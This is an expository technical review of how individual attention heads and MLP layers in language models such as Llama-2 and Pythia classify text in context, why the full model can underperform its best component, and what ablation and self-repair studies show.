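Label words may explain some of the disagreement between templates. The edited QQP template replaces "no" and "yes" with "No" and "Yes", and its correlation with the original is only 0.23. The pairs for SST-2, BoolQ and AGNews differ only in spaces or line breaks, and their correlations average 0.72. "Yes" and "yes" are different tokens with separate rows in the output matrix, so a component can favour "yes" over "no" without favouring "Yes" over "No". Unrelated templates often use different label words too,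 so a low correlation between them could come partly from reading the component through different rows, even if the component does much the same thing. But QQP is only one task, and its component accuracies are also the least stable when only the demonstrations change. A better test would swap the label words on every task and keep the rest of the template the same.

### One line break on AGNews

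Two templates for AGNews contain a news story followed by "Is this a piece of news regarding World, Sports, Business, or Technology?" One puts the question on a new line, and the other separates it from the story with a space.

In the example that Chang and colleagues plot, Llama-2-7B scores 39% when the prompt template includes the line break and 89% when it doesn't. Over five sets of demonstrations, it averages 43.9% with the line break and 88.5% without it. The components' accuracies under the two templates still correlate at 0.81 in the plotted example. The templates share some of their top components, which score above 70% even with the line break, compared with 39% for the full model.

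So the line break barely affects which components can distinguish the topics. But neither measure accounts for the size of each component's contribution, which may have changed a lot. Since accurate components are still present, the full model's error must arise when the contributions are added together.

The other edits had smaller effects. Adding a space after the review raised SST-2 accuracy from 50.6% to 72.7%, and removing a line break raised BoolQ accuracy from 52.5% to 66.7%. The researchers looked for edits that helped, so these figures don't show how much a typical space or line break affects accuracy. But they didn't choose the edits by looking at component accuracies, so this selection shouldn't have inflated the correlations.

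### The same heads at different strengths

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests one way that a prompt can fail while the model still uses the relevant heads. The study compared prompts that describe a task with prompts that only give examples of it, across 13 models and 17 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Its main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

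Some heads have outputs that name the task when multiplied by the output matrix. Head L16H25, for example, produces words like "cities" after "The capital city of Japan is", and also after a list of countries and capitals with no instruction. When the task is to name the company that makes a product, the same head produces "companies". A head counts as a "lexical task head" for a prompt if at least one of its top ten tokens is on a list of words describing the task. It counts as one for a style of prompt if it passes this test on at least 10% of the prompts in that style.

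On prompts that the model answers correctly, an average of 73% of these heads are the same for both styles. When the model gives a wrong answer, fewer of the heads are active and their outputs tend to be smaller. To test whether this matters, the researchers took the heads' average outputs from successful prompts, scaled them up and inserted them into failing prompts. This corrected some of the wrong answers but not all.

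Lexical task heads write the name of the task, but Chang and colleagues calculate component accuracy from label words only, so these heads aren't good components in their sense. Yang, Li and colleagues didn't test the AGNews templates, so weak activation is only a possible explanation for the 39%.

A head can also keep its role while its input signals change. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) compared two templates for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small, which put the two names in a different order. Head L5H9 has almost the same input signals in both templates. Head L9H9, one of the name movers, has the same role in both, but its input signals are completely different. Similar accuracy on two templates therefore doesn't prove that a head makes its prediction in the same way on both.

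### Transfer to new datasets

A component that is good because it picks up something general about a task should also do well on different data. Chang and colleagues tested this by picking the best component on one dataset and scoring it on a related one. They tested transfer from SST-2 to Yelp (business reviews), from MNLI to MedNLI (the same kind of inference on clinical text), and from BoolQ to a set of edited BoolQ questions.

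The table gives accuracies in per cent. "Transferred" is the component picked on the first dataset, and "best" is the most accurate component on the new dataset.

| Model | Yelp: full | transferred | best | MedNLI: full | transferred | best | Edited BoolQ: full | transferred | best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 84.7 | 94.9 | 96.9 | 34.3 | 42.6 | 48.8 | 64.9 | 64.3 | 66.2 |
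| Llama-2-13B | 95.9 | 96.0 | 97.1 | 46.8 | 55.9 | 57.0 | 72.0 | 72.3 | 73.0 |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 97.0 | 95.6 | 97.1 | 57.3 | 61.9 | 62.7 | 74.6 | 73.7 | 74.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 97.8 | 95.9 | 97.9 | 61.0 | 61.3 | 61.6 | 77.3 | 73.9 | 74.8 |

This is stronger evidence than the main experiment because the component is chosen on one set of examples and tested on new ones, so a lucky choice doesn't inflate its accuracy. The transferred component's 9.1-point lead on MedNLI with Llama-2-13B is also far larger than the standard error of about 1.1 points.

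The transferred component beats the full model in 7 of 12 comparisons. In Llama-2-7B, it leads by 10.2 points on Yelp and 8.3 on MedNLI. Mistral's average lead in the main experiment was small enough that selection might have produced it. In this transfer test, however, its component leads by 4.6 points on MedNLI, so the advantage is real at least on that kind of task.

In Llama-3-8B, however, the component chosen on SST-2 does not keep its lead on other datasets. It was 0.9 points more accurate than the full model on SST-2, but it is 1.9 points less accurate on Yelp and 1.7 points less accurate on average across the three new datasets. Its accuracy on Yelp also varies more between prompts, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points compared with 0.4 for the full model. Either the lead on SST-2 was luck, or the component's advantage was specific to film reviews.

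Even when it loses, the transferred component comes close to the best one available. The gap is 2 points or less in 11 of the 12 cases, and the exception is MedNLI with Llama-2-7B, where it is 6.2 points. (In the experiment with opposite instructions, the component to carry over was the worst one.)

### When good components appear during training

The Pythia models let researchers follow components through training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) notes that each model size comes with 154 saved checkpoints, from random weights to weights trained on 300 billion tokens. Chang and colleagues tested 32 evenly spaced checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B on AGNews, each with nine prompts that combined three templates with three sets of demonstrations.

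The full model's accuracy fluctuated during training and varied widely between prompts. The accuracy of the best component at each checkpoint was high early on and soon levelled off. The researchers also traced the components that were best at the last checkpoint back through training. Until about step 75,000 of 143,000, they did worse than the best component at the time, but after that they performed consistently well. The findings were similar on SST-2 and for the smaller Pythia-1.4B. Pythia models did badly on the other tasks at every checkpoint, so it is unknown whether the pattern holds for harder tasks.

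Chang and colleagues conclude that the model can do the task internally before its own answers show it. The early good component supports this, but the contrast between a steady component and an unsteady model is partly due to how they selected the component. They used the test set to select the best component afresh at each checkpoint. If several components fluctuated and different ones were best at different checkpoints, the accuracy of the best one would still look smooth. The components traced back from the end of training don't have this advantage, and they became reliable much later.

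The checkpoints are also about 4,600 steps apart, so they can't show what happened at the very beginning. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) used Pythia models to study when heads with known roles develop. Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens (roughly steps 1,000 to 4,000), during or just before the time the models learned to complete the sentences about two names. The two results are compatible because the full model often fails on AGNews at the template with label words, and the sentences about names don't depend on such a template.

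Other behaviour also moves from one head to another while accuracy stays high. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tested whether Pythia models choose "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" and "is" after "The key to the cabinet". They used one model with 1 billion parameters and ten models with 410 million that differ only in their random seed. The ten smaller models had a median accuracy of 96.9% by step 2,000 and 91.7% at the end of training.

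The researchers measured how much the choice of verb changed when they replaced a head's output. The set of most important heads often changed during training. In the larger model, two heads controlled the choice early on and a different head controlled it later. The set of important neurons in that model changed less. Of the 21 most important neurons at step 18,000, 18 were still among the most important at the end, although by then they were passing their information through another head. Unlike component accuracy, this measure includes a head's indirect effects, but it shows the same kind of turnover as the AGNews experiment.

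Step 75,000 may not be significant in other training runs. Chang and colleagues followed only one run of each model size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared Pythia models trained from ten different seeds and found that the same ability could emerge at quite different points.

### What fine-tuning on medical text changes

Further training on specialised text could move knowledge to different components or change how strongly the existing ones contribute. Keng and Sun (2026) examined this in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* by measuring component accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and in UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical text. Both models have 1,056 components.

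The study used two tasks based on health records. In the first, the model sees a medical term in a note and chooses its definition from five options. The wrong options are definitions of other terms, picked for their similarity to the right one. In the second, the model decides whether a term in a note is jargon that a layperson wouldn't understand. The test sets contained 1,495 and 2,990 examples, and the prompts had no demonstrations.

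| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: full | best component | UltraMedical: full | best component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a definition | 76.1 | 75.5 | 74.1 | 72.4 |
| Identifying jargon | 58.8 | 61.3 | 53.1 | 58.6 |

The medical model, UltraMedical, did worse on both tasks, though the gap on definitions is small enough to be due to chance. On jargon, its main error was calling ordinary words jargon, which accounted for 367 of the 368 examples that only UltraMedical got wrong.

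To compare how the two models rank their components, Keng and Sun used a weighted version of Kendall's tau. The ordinary version looks at every pair of components and checks whether both models put them in the same order. It ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The weighted version counts some pairs more than others:

$$\tau_w = \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, s_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}}$$

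Here $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the models agree on the order of components $i$ and $j$ and −1 if they disagree. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the sum of four terms, $1/(r+1)$ for each component's rank $r$ in each model, counting from 0 at the top. If both models have the same top two components, that pair has a weight of 3, while a pair ranked around 500 in both models has a weight of about 0.008.

The result was 0.72 on definitions (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.76) and 0.59 on jargon (0.47 to 0.65). Keng and Sun conclude that fine-tuning mostly changed how much components contribute and left the relevant knowledge where it was. They note that the conclusion applies only to direct contributions and that they tested only one pair of models.

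The calculation may have a problem. According to its appendix, the study negated the accuracies before passing them to SciPy, a standard Python library, so that the best components would get the most weight. But SciPy's function already gives the most weight to the largest values by default, so negating the accuracies would put the most weight on the worst components. In that case, 0.72 and 0.59 would mainly measure agreement at the bottom of the rankings.

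The lists of top components don't depend on this calculation. On definitions, four of the top five are the same in both models: L17H24, L26H3, L31H1 and the MLP layer in layer 29. On jargon, the two lists share no components. That isn't strong evidence of a reorganisation, because the five accuracies in each list are within about 1.4 points of each other and each has a standard error of 0.9 points. The labels are also noisy. Medical experts had marked all the terms as hard for lay readers, but the study reclassified some as ordinary words when an automatic comparison found their medical definition similar enough to an everyday one.

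It's also puzzling that in the study's heatmaps of component accuracy, the lower layers are described as having "near-zero" accuracy on the definition task. The correct answers are spread evenly over five letters, so a component that always answered "A" would score about 20%, as should one with no information about the answer. A score near zero would mean that the component reliably avoided the right answer, and it's very unlikely that most components in the lower layers do this.

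One possible explanation is that the colour scale starts at chance, so "near-zero" means close to 20%. Another is that the heatmaps count a component as correct only if the right letter beats every token in the vocabulary, but the stated method compares just the five letters, and a single head scoring 75.5% would be surprising under the stricter rule. The study doesn't settle the question, so its heatmaps don't reliably show what the lower layers do.

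Keng and Sun also tested whether components that recognise medical jargon also recognise materials science jargon. They looked for components of the Instruct model that ranked in the top 50 on both jargon tasks but not on BoolQ, a control without jargon. Nine qualified, whereas about two would have if the rankings had been unrelated. Among them, head L20H10 scored 76.9% on materials science, compared with 73.9% for the full model, and 50.5% on BoolQ.

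The same head scored only 56.2% on medical jargon, so the evidence that it detects jargon in general is weak. In the materials science task, the jargon includes names of materials and their properties, while the other words only sound technical. A head that responded to names of materials would do well on this task without detecting jargon more broadly. The component scores for each task also came from a single prompt template. Since component accuracies in Chang and colleagues' study changed so much between templates, L20H10 might not stand out under a different one.

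## How can the full model do worse than one of its parts?

A model's margin is the sum of its components' margins, so the other components can outweigh an accurate one. They can push the sum towards the same label on every example, or add variation unrelated to the correct answer. Both lower accuracy, but they need different fixes.

### Offset, signal and noise

Take a two-label task with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. Let $m_j(x)$ be the margin of component $j$ on review $x$, where values above zero favour "positive". The component's offset $b_j$ is its average margin over the test set, and $s_j(x)$ is the part that varies from review to review:

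$$m_j(x) = b_j + s_j(x)$$

Adding up all the components gives the full margin:

$$M(x) = \sum_j b_j + \sum_j s_j(x) = b + S(x)$$

The model predicts "positive" when $S(x)$ is greater than $-b$. The total offset $b$ only moves the point at which the answer changes and contains no information about any particular review.

The varying part can be split again. Let $y$ be +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and let $\delta$ be half the difference between the average margins on the two kinds of review. Then

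$$M(x) = b + y\,\delta + \varepsilon(x)$$

where $\delta$ is the signal and $\varepsilon(x)$ is noise that averages zero within each label. Without noise, the model would get every review right as long as $\delta$ was larger than the size of $b$.

Offsets can build up even when no single component contributes much. If each of Llama-2-7B's 1,056 components favoured "negative" by just 0.002, the total offset would be −2.1. Signals partly cancel, because good components add to $\delta$ and bad ones subtract from it. Noise builds up slowly if the components' errors are independent, and much faster if the errors are shared.

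Training does not ensure that these totals give the right answer for a particular task. Chang and colleagues point out that every direct contribution enters the sum with a weight of 1, which may not be the best choice for classification. Pretraining set how strongly each component writes based on all kinds of text, and questions about film reviews are a tiny part of that text.

An offset can be useful in general text. Suppose "negative" follows a certain kind of wording four times as often as "positive". With no other evidence, the best margin is $-\log 4 \approx -1.39$. On a test set with equal numbers of each label, the same offset causes errors.

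Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, use Bayes' rule to show what a correct margin would require. Write $P^*$ for the true probabilities and $P$ for the model's. For two labels, their result is

$$\log\frac{P^*(+\mid x)}{P^*(-\mid x)} = M(x) + \log\frac{P^*(x\mid +)\,P(x\mid -)}{P^*(x\mid -)\,P(x\mid +)} + \log\frac{P^*(+)\,P(-)}{P^*(-)\,P(+)}$$

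The last term corrects the model's estimate of how common each label is, given the prompt. It is the same for every review, so a constant shift can make this correction. The middle term corrects the model's estimate of which texts go with which label, and it changes from one review to the next.

### A worked example

The table shows invented margins for three components on four reviews. A is good, B is bad, and C is label-biased.

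| | Positive review 1 | Positive review 2 | Negative review 1 | Negative review 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 | +0.8 | −0.7 | −1.0 | 100% |
| B | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.4 | 0% |
| C | −1.6 | −1.5 | −1.7 | −1.8 | 50% |
| A + B + C | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.1 | −2.4 | 50% |
| A + B + C + 1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.6 | −0.9 | 100% |
| A + B | +0.6 | +0.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 100% |
| A + C | −0.6 | −0.7 | −2.4 | −2.8 | 50% |

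The full sum classifies every review as negative because its offset is −1.625, nearly all of it from C, while its signal is only 0.625. Either adding 1.5 to every margin or dropping C fixes this.

Dropping B doesn't help, although B is wrong on every review and C is right on half of them. Without B, the signal rises to 0.975, but the offset stays at −1.625 because B's offset is zero. So the component with the lowest accuracy isn't necessarily the one that causes the errors. Multiplying A by anything above 2.25 would also make the sum right on all four reviews.

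Now replace B and C with a noisy component, D.

| | Positive review 1 | Positive review 2 | Negative review 1 | Negative review 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | −2.0 | +0.1 | +1.5 | −0.1 | 50% |
| A + D | −1.0 | +0.9 | +0.8 | −1.1 | 50% |
| A + 0.3 × D | +0.4 | +0.83 | −0.25 | −1.03 | 100% |

The sum again scores 50%, but its offset is only −0.1. One negative review now has a higher margin than one of the positive reviews, so no cut-off separates the two kinds, and the best one gets three of the four right. Multiplying D by 0.3 fixes the sum because D's large margins on two of the reviews no longer outweigh A's.

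(With only four reviews, D's margins happen to be lower on the positive ones. Over a large test set, pure noise would show almost no such difference.)

### Why accuracy can't tell them apart

Both failing sums have 50% accuracy, but a ranking measure can distinguish the one that needs a shift from the one that needs a change inside the sum. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots, for every possible cut-off, the share of positive reviews above it against the share of negative reviews above it. The area under this curve (AUC) equals the share of positive-negative pairs that the margins rank correctly. Adding a constant to every margin leaves the order unchanged, so the AUC doesn't depend on the offset.

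A + B + C has an AUC of 1 because both positive reviews have higher margins than both negative ones. A + D ranks only three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75.

If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta+b}{\sigma}\right)+\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta-b}{\sigma}\right)\right], \qquad \text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

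With a signal of 1, an offset of 1 and a noise level of 0.5, a model scores 75% and has an AUC of 0.998. A model with no offset and a signal about two-thirds of its noise level also scores 75%, but its AUC is 0.83. The best shift would raise the first model's score to about 98% but would not improve the second's.

Llama-2-7B's near-chance accuracy with its worst SST-2 template could come from a large offset or from noise that swamps the signal. Counting how often the model predicts each label would help, since a large offset makes nearly all predictions the same, but a model with no signal can also give the same answer every time. Chang and colleagues report neither these counts nor the AUC for this template. It is just as hard to tell from accuracy alone why the line break hurts performance on AGNews.

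The AUC has to be computed separately for each prompt, because pooling margins from prompts with different offsets would scramble the ranking. We can't tell from an AUC below 1 which components are noisy or whether rescaling them would help.

### What a shift can and can't repair

Gundem and colleagues show that many calibration methods amount to shifting the model's decision threshold. They illustrate the limits of this with an invented two-label classifier that is right 30% of the time. Its signal has the wrong sign, like component B's, so the best shift makes it give the same answer every time, which raises its accuracy to only 50%. Shifting and reversing it raises its accuracy to 80%.

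Their own method replaces the margin $M$ with $wM + b'$ and learns both numbers. With two labels, only the sign of $w$ affects which answers a model can reach, because any positive $w$ just moves the cut-off. With more labels, each has its own $w$ relative to a reference label, so the sizes also matter. On SST-5, the method learned an average weight of −0.19 in Qwen2-7B-Instruct for "negative" relative to "very negative", so the full model's preference between these two neighbouring labels was backwards. But shifting or reversing the total can't raise A + D above 75%, because neither changes how much D contributes relative to A.

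Changes to a prompt can themselves act like a shift and a rescaling. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, asked four models yes/no questions about images, with and without an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a benchmark about which objects an image contains, the new margin was close to

$$M_{\text{new}} = 0.55\,M_{\text{old}} - 1.05$$

This line accounts for 90% of the variation in the new margins. The cut-off is an old margin of 1.91, so an answer with an old margin of 1.5 flips from "yes" to "no", but one with an old margin of 3 stays "yes". As expected, answers with small margins flipped most often.

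The flips were also mostly in one direction, whereas noise would have caused changes both ways. With a sentence saying that the passage was possibly related to the image, Qwen2-VL-7B changed 42.0% of its answers on another benchmark, MME, and its share of "yes" answers fell by 41.7 points, so nearly every change was from "yes" to "no".

A simple explanation is that a head's attention weights sum to one, so an added passage takes weight away from the image and the question. If their share falls to $\lambda$, the head's output becomes $\lambda$ times the old output plus $1-\lambda$ times what the passage contributes. To a first approximation, the margin changes the same way, so the old margin shrinks and the passage adds an offset.

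The straight line doesn't explain every result. On GQA, a benchmark about objects and their relations, LLaVA's fitted offset was −0.92, yet its share of "yes" answers rose by 2.3 points. The line fits less well on GQA, accounting for 74% of the variation. The study measured whole models, so it doesn't show which components cause the offset.

### Why components don't behave like a jury

Combining many imperfect classifiers often works better than using one. The classic argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem. As *When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) explains, if jurors decide independently and each is right with the same probability above one half, a majority vote becomes more reliable as jurors are added. If each juror is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 65% of the time with three jurors and about 98% of the time with 101.

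Many components do no better than chance, because some are label-biased and others score far below chance. When voters are independent and equally reliable on both labels, the best weight for a voter with accuracy $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This is 2.4 for a voter who is right 92% of the time, 0 for one at chance and −2.4 for one who is right 8% of the time. A transformer doesn't weight its components this way. It adds up their margins, so a component's influence depends on the size of its margins, regardless of its accuracy.

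When voters differ in accuracy, their majority can be right less often than the best voter, even if every voter is better than chance. If three independent voters are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, their majority is right 79% of the time. So it isn't necessarily strange for a sum of components to be less accurate than its best component.

Theisen and colleagues compare a vote with its average member instead. Let $W$ be the share of voters who are wrong on a random example. They call an ensemble competent if, for every $t$ between 0 and ½,

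$$P\big(W \in [t, \tfrac{1}{2})\big) \ge P\big(W \in [\tfrac{1}{2}, 1-t]\big)$$

An ensemble is competent if, roughly, the right answer wins narrowly at least as often as it loses by the same margin. A competent ensemble's majority vote provably makes no more errors than its members do on average. Without this condition, the vote can make twice as many. For example, if 51 of 101 voters are wrong on the same 40% of the questions and nobody is wrong on the rest, the average voter has an error rate of about 20%, but the vote has an error rate of 40%.

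Components A, B and C meet the condition. Their average accuracy and the accuracy of their majority vote are both 50%, while A alone scores 100%. Real models may well meet it too, since the average component is probably much less accurate than the full model on most tasks. Components also differ from the members of the ensembles that Theisen and colleagues found to be competent, which were complete classifiers trained for the task. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) adds that a finite set of voters can fail the condition because of ties, but ties hardly matter when a model sums real-valued margins.

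Independence fails as well, because the components all read from the same residual stream. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of correlated errors. If $N$ voters are each right with probability $p$, and the average correlation between any two being right is $\rho$, the share of correct votes has variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\big(1+(N-1)\rho\big)$$

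As $N$ grows, this variance approaches $p(1-p)\rho$ instead of zero. With 1,056 voters and a correlation of 0.2, it is the same as for five independent voters. If five independent voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right only 68% of the time. The same factor applies to the noise in a sum of margins, although nobody seems to have published the average correlation between components' errors.

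Votes among whole models have this problem too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to these shared errors, though weaker models could have lowered the score even if errors were independent. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a model of correlated errors to votes from 28 language models and uses it to choose how many votes a decision should require. Like calibration, this changes a cut-off without changing the voters.

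The comparison with ensembles is partly right. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that the part of a language model's loss that depends on depth falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. It attributes this to similar layers averaging out one another's errors, which would also explain why models often still work when a layer is removed. But this result concerns general text prediction, the task that pretraining optimised, and errors that average out over all text can still add up on two label words in one template.

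### A theory of signal and noise

*In-context classification* (Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues, 2026) derives how signal and noise arise in a much simpler model. Each prompt has its own hidden rule, a direction in a space with many dimensions. Inputs are random points, and the further a point lies along that direction, the more likely it is to have label 1. The model receives labelled points and has to classify a new one.

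It uses a single layer of linear attention, which weights the demonstrations by dot products without the softmax of an ordinary transformer. When the dimension, the number of demonstrations and the number of pretraining prompts are all large, its output logit $R$ behaves like

$$R = \kappa\,T + \sqrt{V}\,G, \qquad V = \frac{a_2}{2\alpha} + (a_2 - a_1^2)\,c^2$$

Here $T$ is the true log-odds of label 1, $\kappa$ is a scaling factor, and $G$ is standard normal noise. The number of demonstrations per dimension is $\alpha$, and $c$ depends on how closely the labels follow the rule. The numbers $a_1$ and $a_2$ summarise the matrix the model learned in pretraining.

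The first part of $V$ exists because a limited number of demonstrations gives only a rough estimate of the hidden direction. It shrinks as the prompt gets longer. The second part comes from limited pretraining. With unlimited pretraining prompts, the learned matrix would treat all directions alike, and $a_2$ would equal $a_1^2$. With a finite number, it favours some directions by chance, which adds noise that longer prompts can't remove.

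Rysmakhanov and colleagues call a model calibrated if, for example, label 1 is correct in 80% of the cases where the model gives it a probability of 80%. This differs from calibration in the sense of correcting for label preferences. Doubling $R$ wouldn't change any predicted label, but it would make the probabilities more extreme. Accuracy therefore depends only on the size of the signal relative to the noise, while calibration also depends on the overall scale. More pretraining reduces the noise but doesn't always improve calibration, and the model can move between too little and too much confidence.

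The theory has no counterpart to component C. In it, the output is proportional to the new input and the inputs are centred on zero, so the average logit is zero and no label gets a constant advantage. The theory can describe errors like those of A + D, but not a model that classifies every review as negative.

Its formula closely matches simulations and fully trained linear-attention models, although the derivation relies on several unproved assumptions. The match is only qualitative for one layer of softmax attention. Longer prompts bring that model's logits closer to the true ones, but its logits vary less than the theory predicts, and more pretraining doesn't consistently make them more accurate.

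Large language models depart further from the theory, in which more demonstrations always reduce errors because linear attention averages over them. When Chang and colleagues used 24 demonstrations instead of three or four, Llama-2-7B's average accuracy rose by only 2.6 points, and Mistral-Instruct-7B's fell by 2.3. Offsets may be part of the reason, since a preference that comes from the template or the label words wouldn't average out over more demonstrations.

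## What happens when components are removed?

Removing the 50 most accurate components from Llama-2-7B lowers its accuracy on film reviews and news topics to close to chance. Removing the 50 least accurate components changes it much less. But a removal also affects later components, causing some to fail and others to compensate, so the drop in accuracy doesn't measure only the removed component's own contribution.

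### Two ways to take a component out

Removing a component means setting its output to zero while the model is running. Every later component then gets a different input and may produce a different output. This differs from dropping the component's direct contribution from the final sum after a run, which leaves all the other terms unchanged.

Let $m_k$ be the margin of component $k$ in the unaltered run and $m'_k$ its margin in a run without component $j$. The difference between the two full margins is

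$$M - M' = m_j + \sum_{k \neq j} (m_k - m'_k)$$

The first term is the direct contribution of component $j$, and the sum is the change in everything else. On a positive review, the sum is above zero if other components depended on $j$ to favour "positive", and below zero if they compensate for its removal.

The table shows two invented cases. In the first, two later heads each add 1.0 to the margin, but only if an early head has marked the review as positive. In the second, a backup head writes nothing while the main head is working and adds 0.8 when the main head is missing.

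| Component taken out | Its own margin | Full margin | After dropping its term | After removing it during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early head that two others rely on | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Head with a backup | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Direct contributions make the early head look unimportant, and removal makes the head with a backup look unimportant.

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) point out in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* that setting a component's output to zero also shifts the network's internal values away from their usual range, so it doesn't really remove the component. A later component may then fail because its input is unusual, even if it never used the missing information. Replacing the output with its average, as McDougall and colleagues did for L10H7, is a milder change.

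### The best and worst 50 components

Chang and colleagues ranked the components of Llama-2-7B by accuracy on each of four tasks, removed the top or bottom 50 (about 5% of the total), and ran the same 15 prompts again. These are the average accuracies in per cent:

| Task | Chance | Full model | Without the best 50 | Without the worst 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50 | 75.8 | 53.4 | 72.3 |
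| RTE | 50 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 65.4 |
| MNLI | 33.3 | 34.4 | 34.3 | 35.7 |
| AGNews | 25 | 70.0 | 26.8 | 72.6 |

On three of the four tasks, the best components clearly matter more than the worst ones. The MNLI results are not very informative, because the model's accuracy was already near chance and could hardly fall further.

Removing the 50 worst components, which lower the logit of the right label, didn't consistently improve the model. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points on AGNews, but its standard deviation between prompts there is about 20 points. On SST-2 and RTE it fell by 3.5 points. Perhaps later components use the outputs of the bad ones, or the bad ones had offsets that helped to balance the labels. Dropping only the 50 components' direct contributions from the final sum would help to separate these explanations, but Chang and colleagues don't report that test.

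The researchers also didn't remove 50 random components for comparison, so some of the damage could come from losing any 50. MLP layers are far larger than attention heads. If the best 50 included more MLP layers than the worst 50, that could explain part of the difference.

### A comparison with random removal

In their study of medical jargon, Keng and Sun removed the most accurate components of each model one after another, without putting any back. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen components.

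On the task of choosing a definition, removing the top 20 components, less than 2% of the total, was enough to lower accuracy to the chance level of 20%. Removing components at random lowered accuracy much more slowly, so the number of components removed doesn't fully explain the drop.

On jargon identification, the two curves were shallow and nearly identical. Keng and Sun conclude that this task relies on many components together. They may be right, but both models started less than 10 points above chance. Accuracy had little room to fall, so even removing a few essential components would produce a shallow curve.

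The control isn't perfect on definitions either. The random components came from a single draw that excluded the top 20 and did not separate heads from MLP layers. The medical model's five most accurate components include two MLP layers, while a random set of 20 would contain fewer than one on average. In these models, an MLP layer has more than a hundred times as many parameters as a head. A fairer control would remove the same number of heads and the same number of MLP layers as the targeted removal.

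Another difficulty is that the removal applied at every token position, while component accuracy describes only the last one. Some of the damage may therefore have happened while the model was processing the medical note, before it answered.

### Accurate heads that the model can spare

Keng and Sun also removed single components. Removing head L17H24 lowered the general model's score on definitions by 6.5 points and the medical model's by 7.3. No other removal they list caused a drop of more than 0.7 points.

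In the general model, head L31H1 alone scores 74.4%, within 2 points of the full model, but removing it lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points. The most damaging of ten random removals lowered it by the same amount. In the medical model, L31H1 is the most accurate component, and removing it lowers accuracy by just 0.27 points. So the top components are essential as a group, but removing most of them individually has little effect.

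Earlier work on pruning found that many attention heads can be removed with little effect. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed the 96 self-attention heads in a translation model's encoder one at a time. Only eight of the removals changed translation quality significantly, and half of those improved it. The researchers could also remove about 20% of the translation model's heads at once, and about 40% of those in the language model BERT, without a noticeable loss in performance.

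Michel and colleagues' result is compatible with the collapse of Llama-2-7B after losing 5% of its components, because they removed the least important heads first, while Chang and colleagues started with the most accurate components.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) went further in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*. They removed 38 of 48 encoder heads from an English-Russian translation model and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. They kept training the model while pruning it, so the remaining heads could learn to take over. The result shows that a model can learn to work without most of its encoder heads, but the removed heads may have been useful before pruning.

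Both studies measured performance on a whole task or dataset, so a head that is dispensable on average could still matter for a few unusual inputs.

### Self-repair

Removing a component may have little effect if later components compensate for it, which researchers call self-repair. In GPT-2 Small, Wang, Variengien and colleagues removed the name-mover heads, which raise the logit of "Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John. The model's preference for "Mary" fell by only about 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over.

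Later layers of a language model can compensate when an attention layer is removed. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, could plausibly teach a model to do this, but McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that it happens even in models trained without dropout.

Bad components can produce self-repair too. Suppose a copying head adds 1.0 to the margin and a copy-suppressing head responds by subtracting 0.4, which leaves 0.6. Removing the copying head leaves the other head with nothing to suppress, so its contribution rises from −0.4 to 0. The margin falls by only 0.6, although the removed head was adding 1.0. McDougall and colleagues estimated that copy suppression explains 39% of self-repair in the task with two names.

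The final normalisation also offsets part of a removal's effect, because removing a component often shrinks the divisor and so enlarges the remaining contributions. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that this can restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect. They observed self-repair on ordinary text in several model families, but it was usually incomplete, varied a lot between prompts and sometimes overcompensated.

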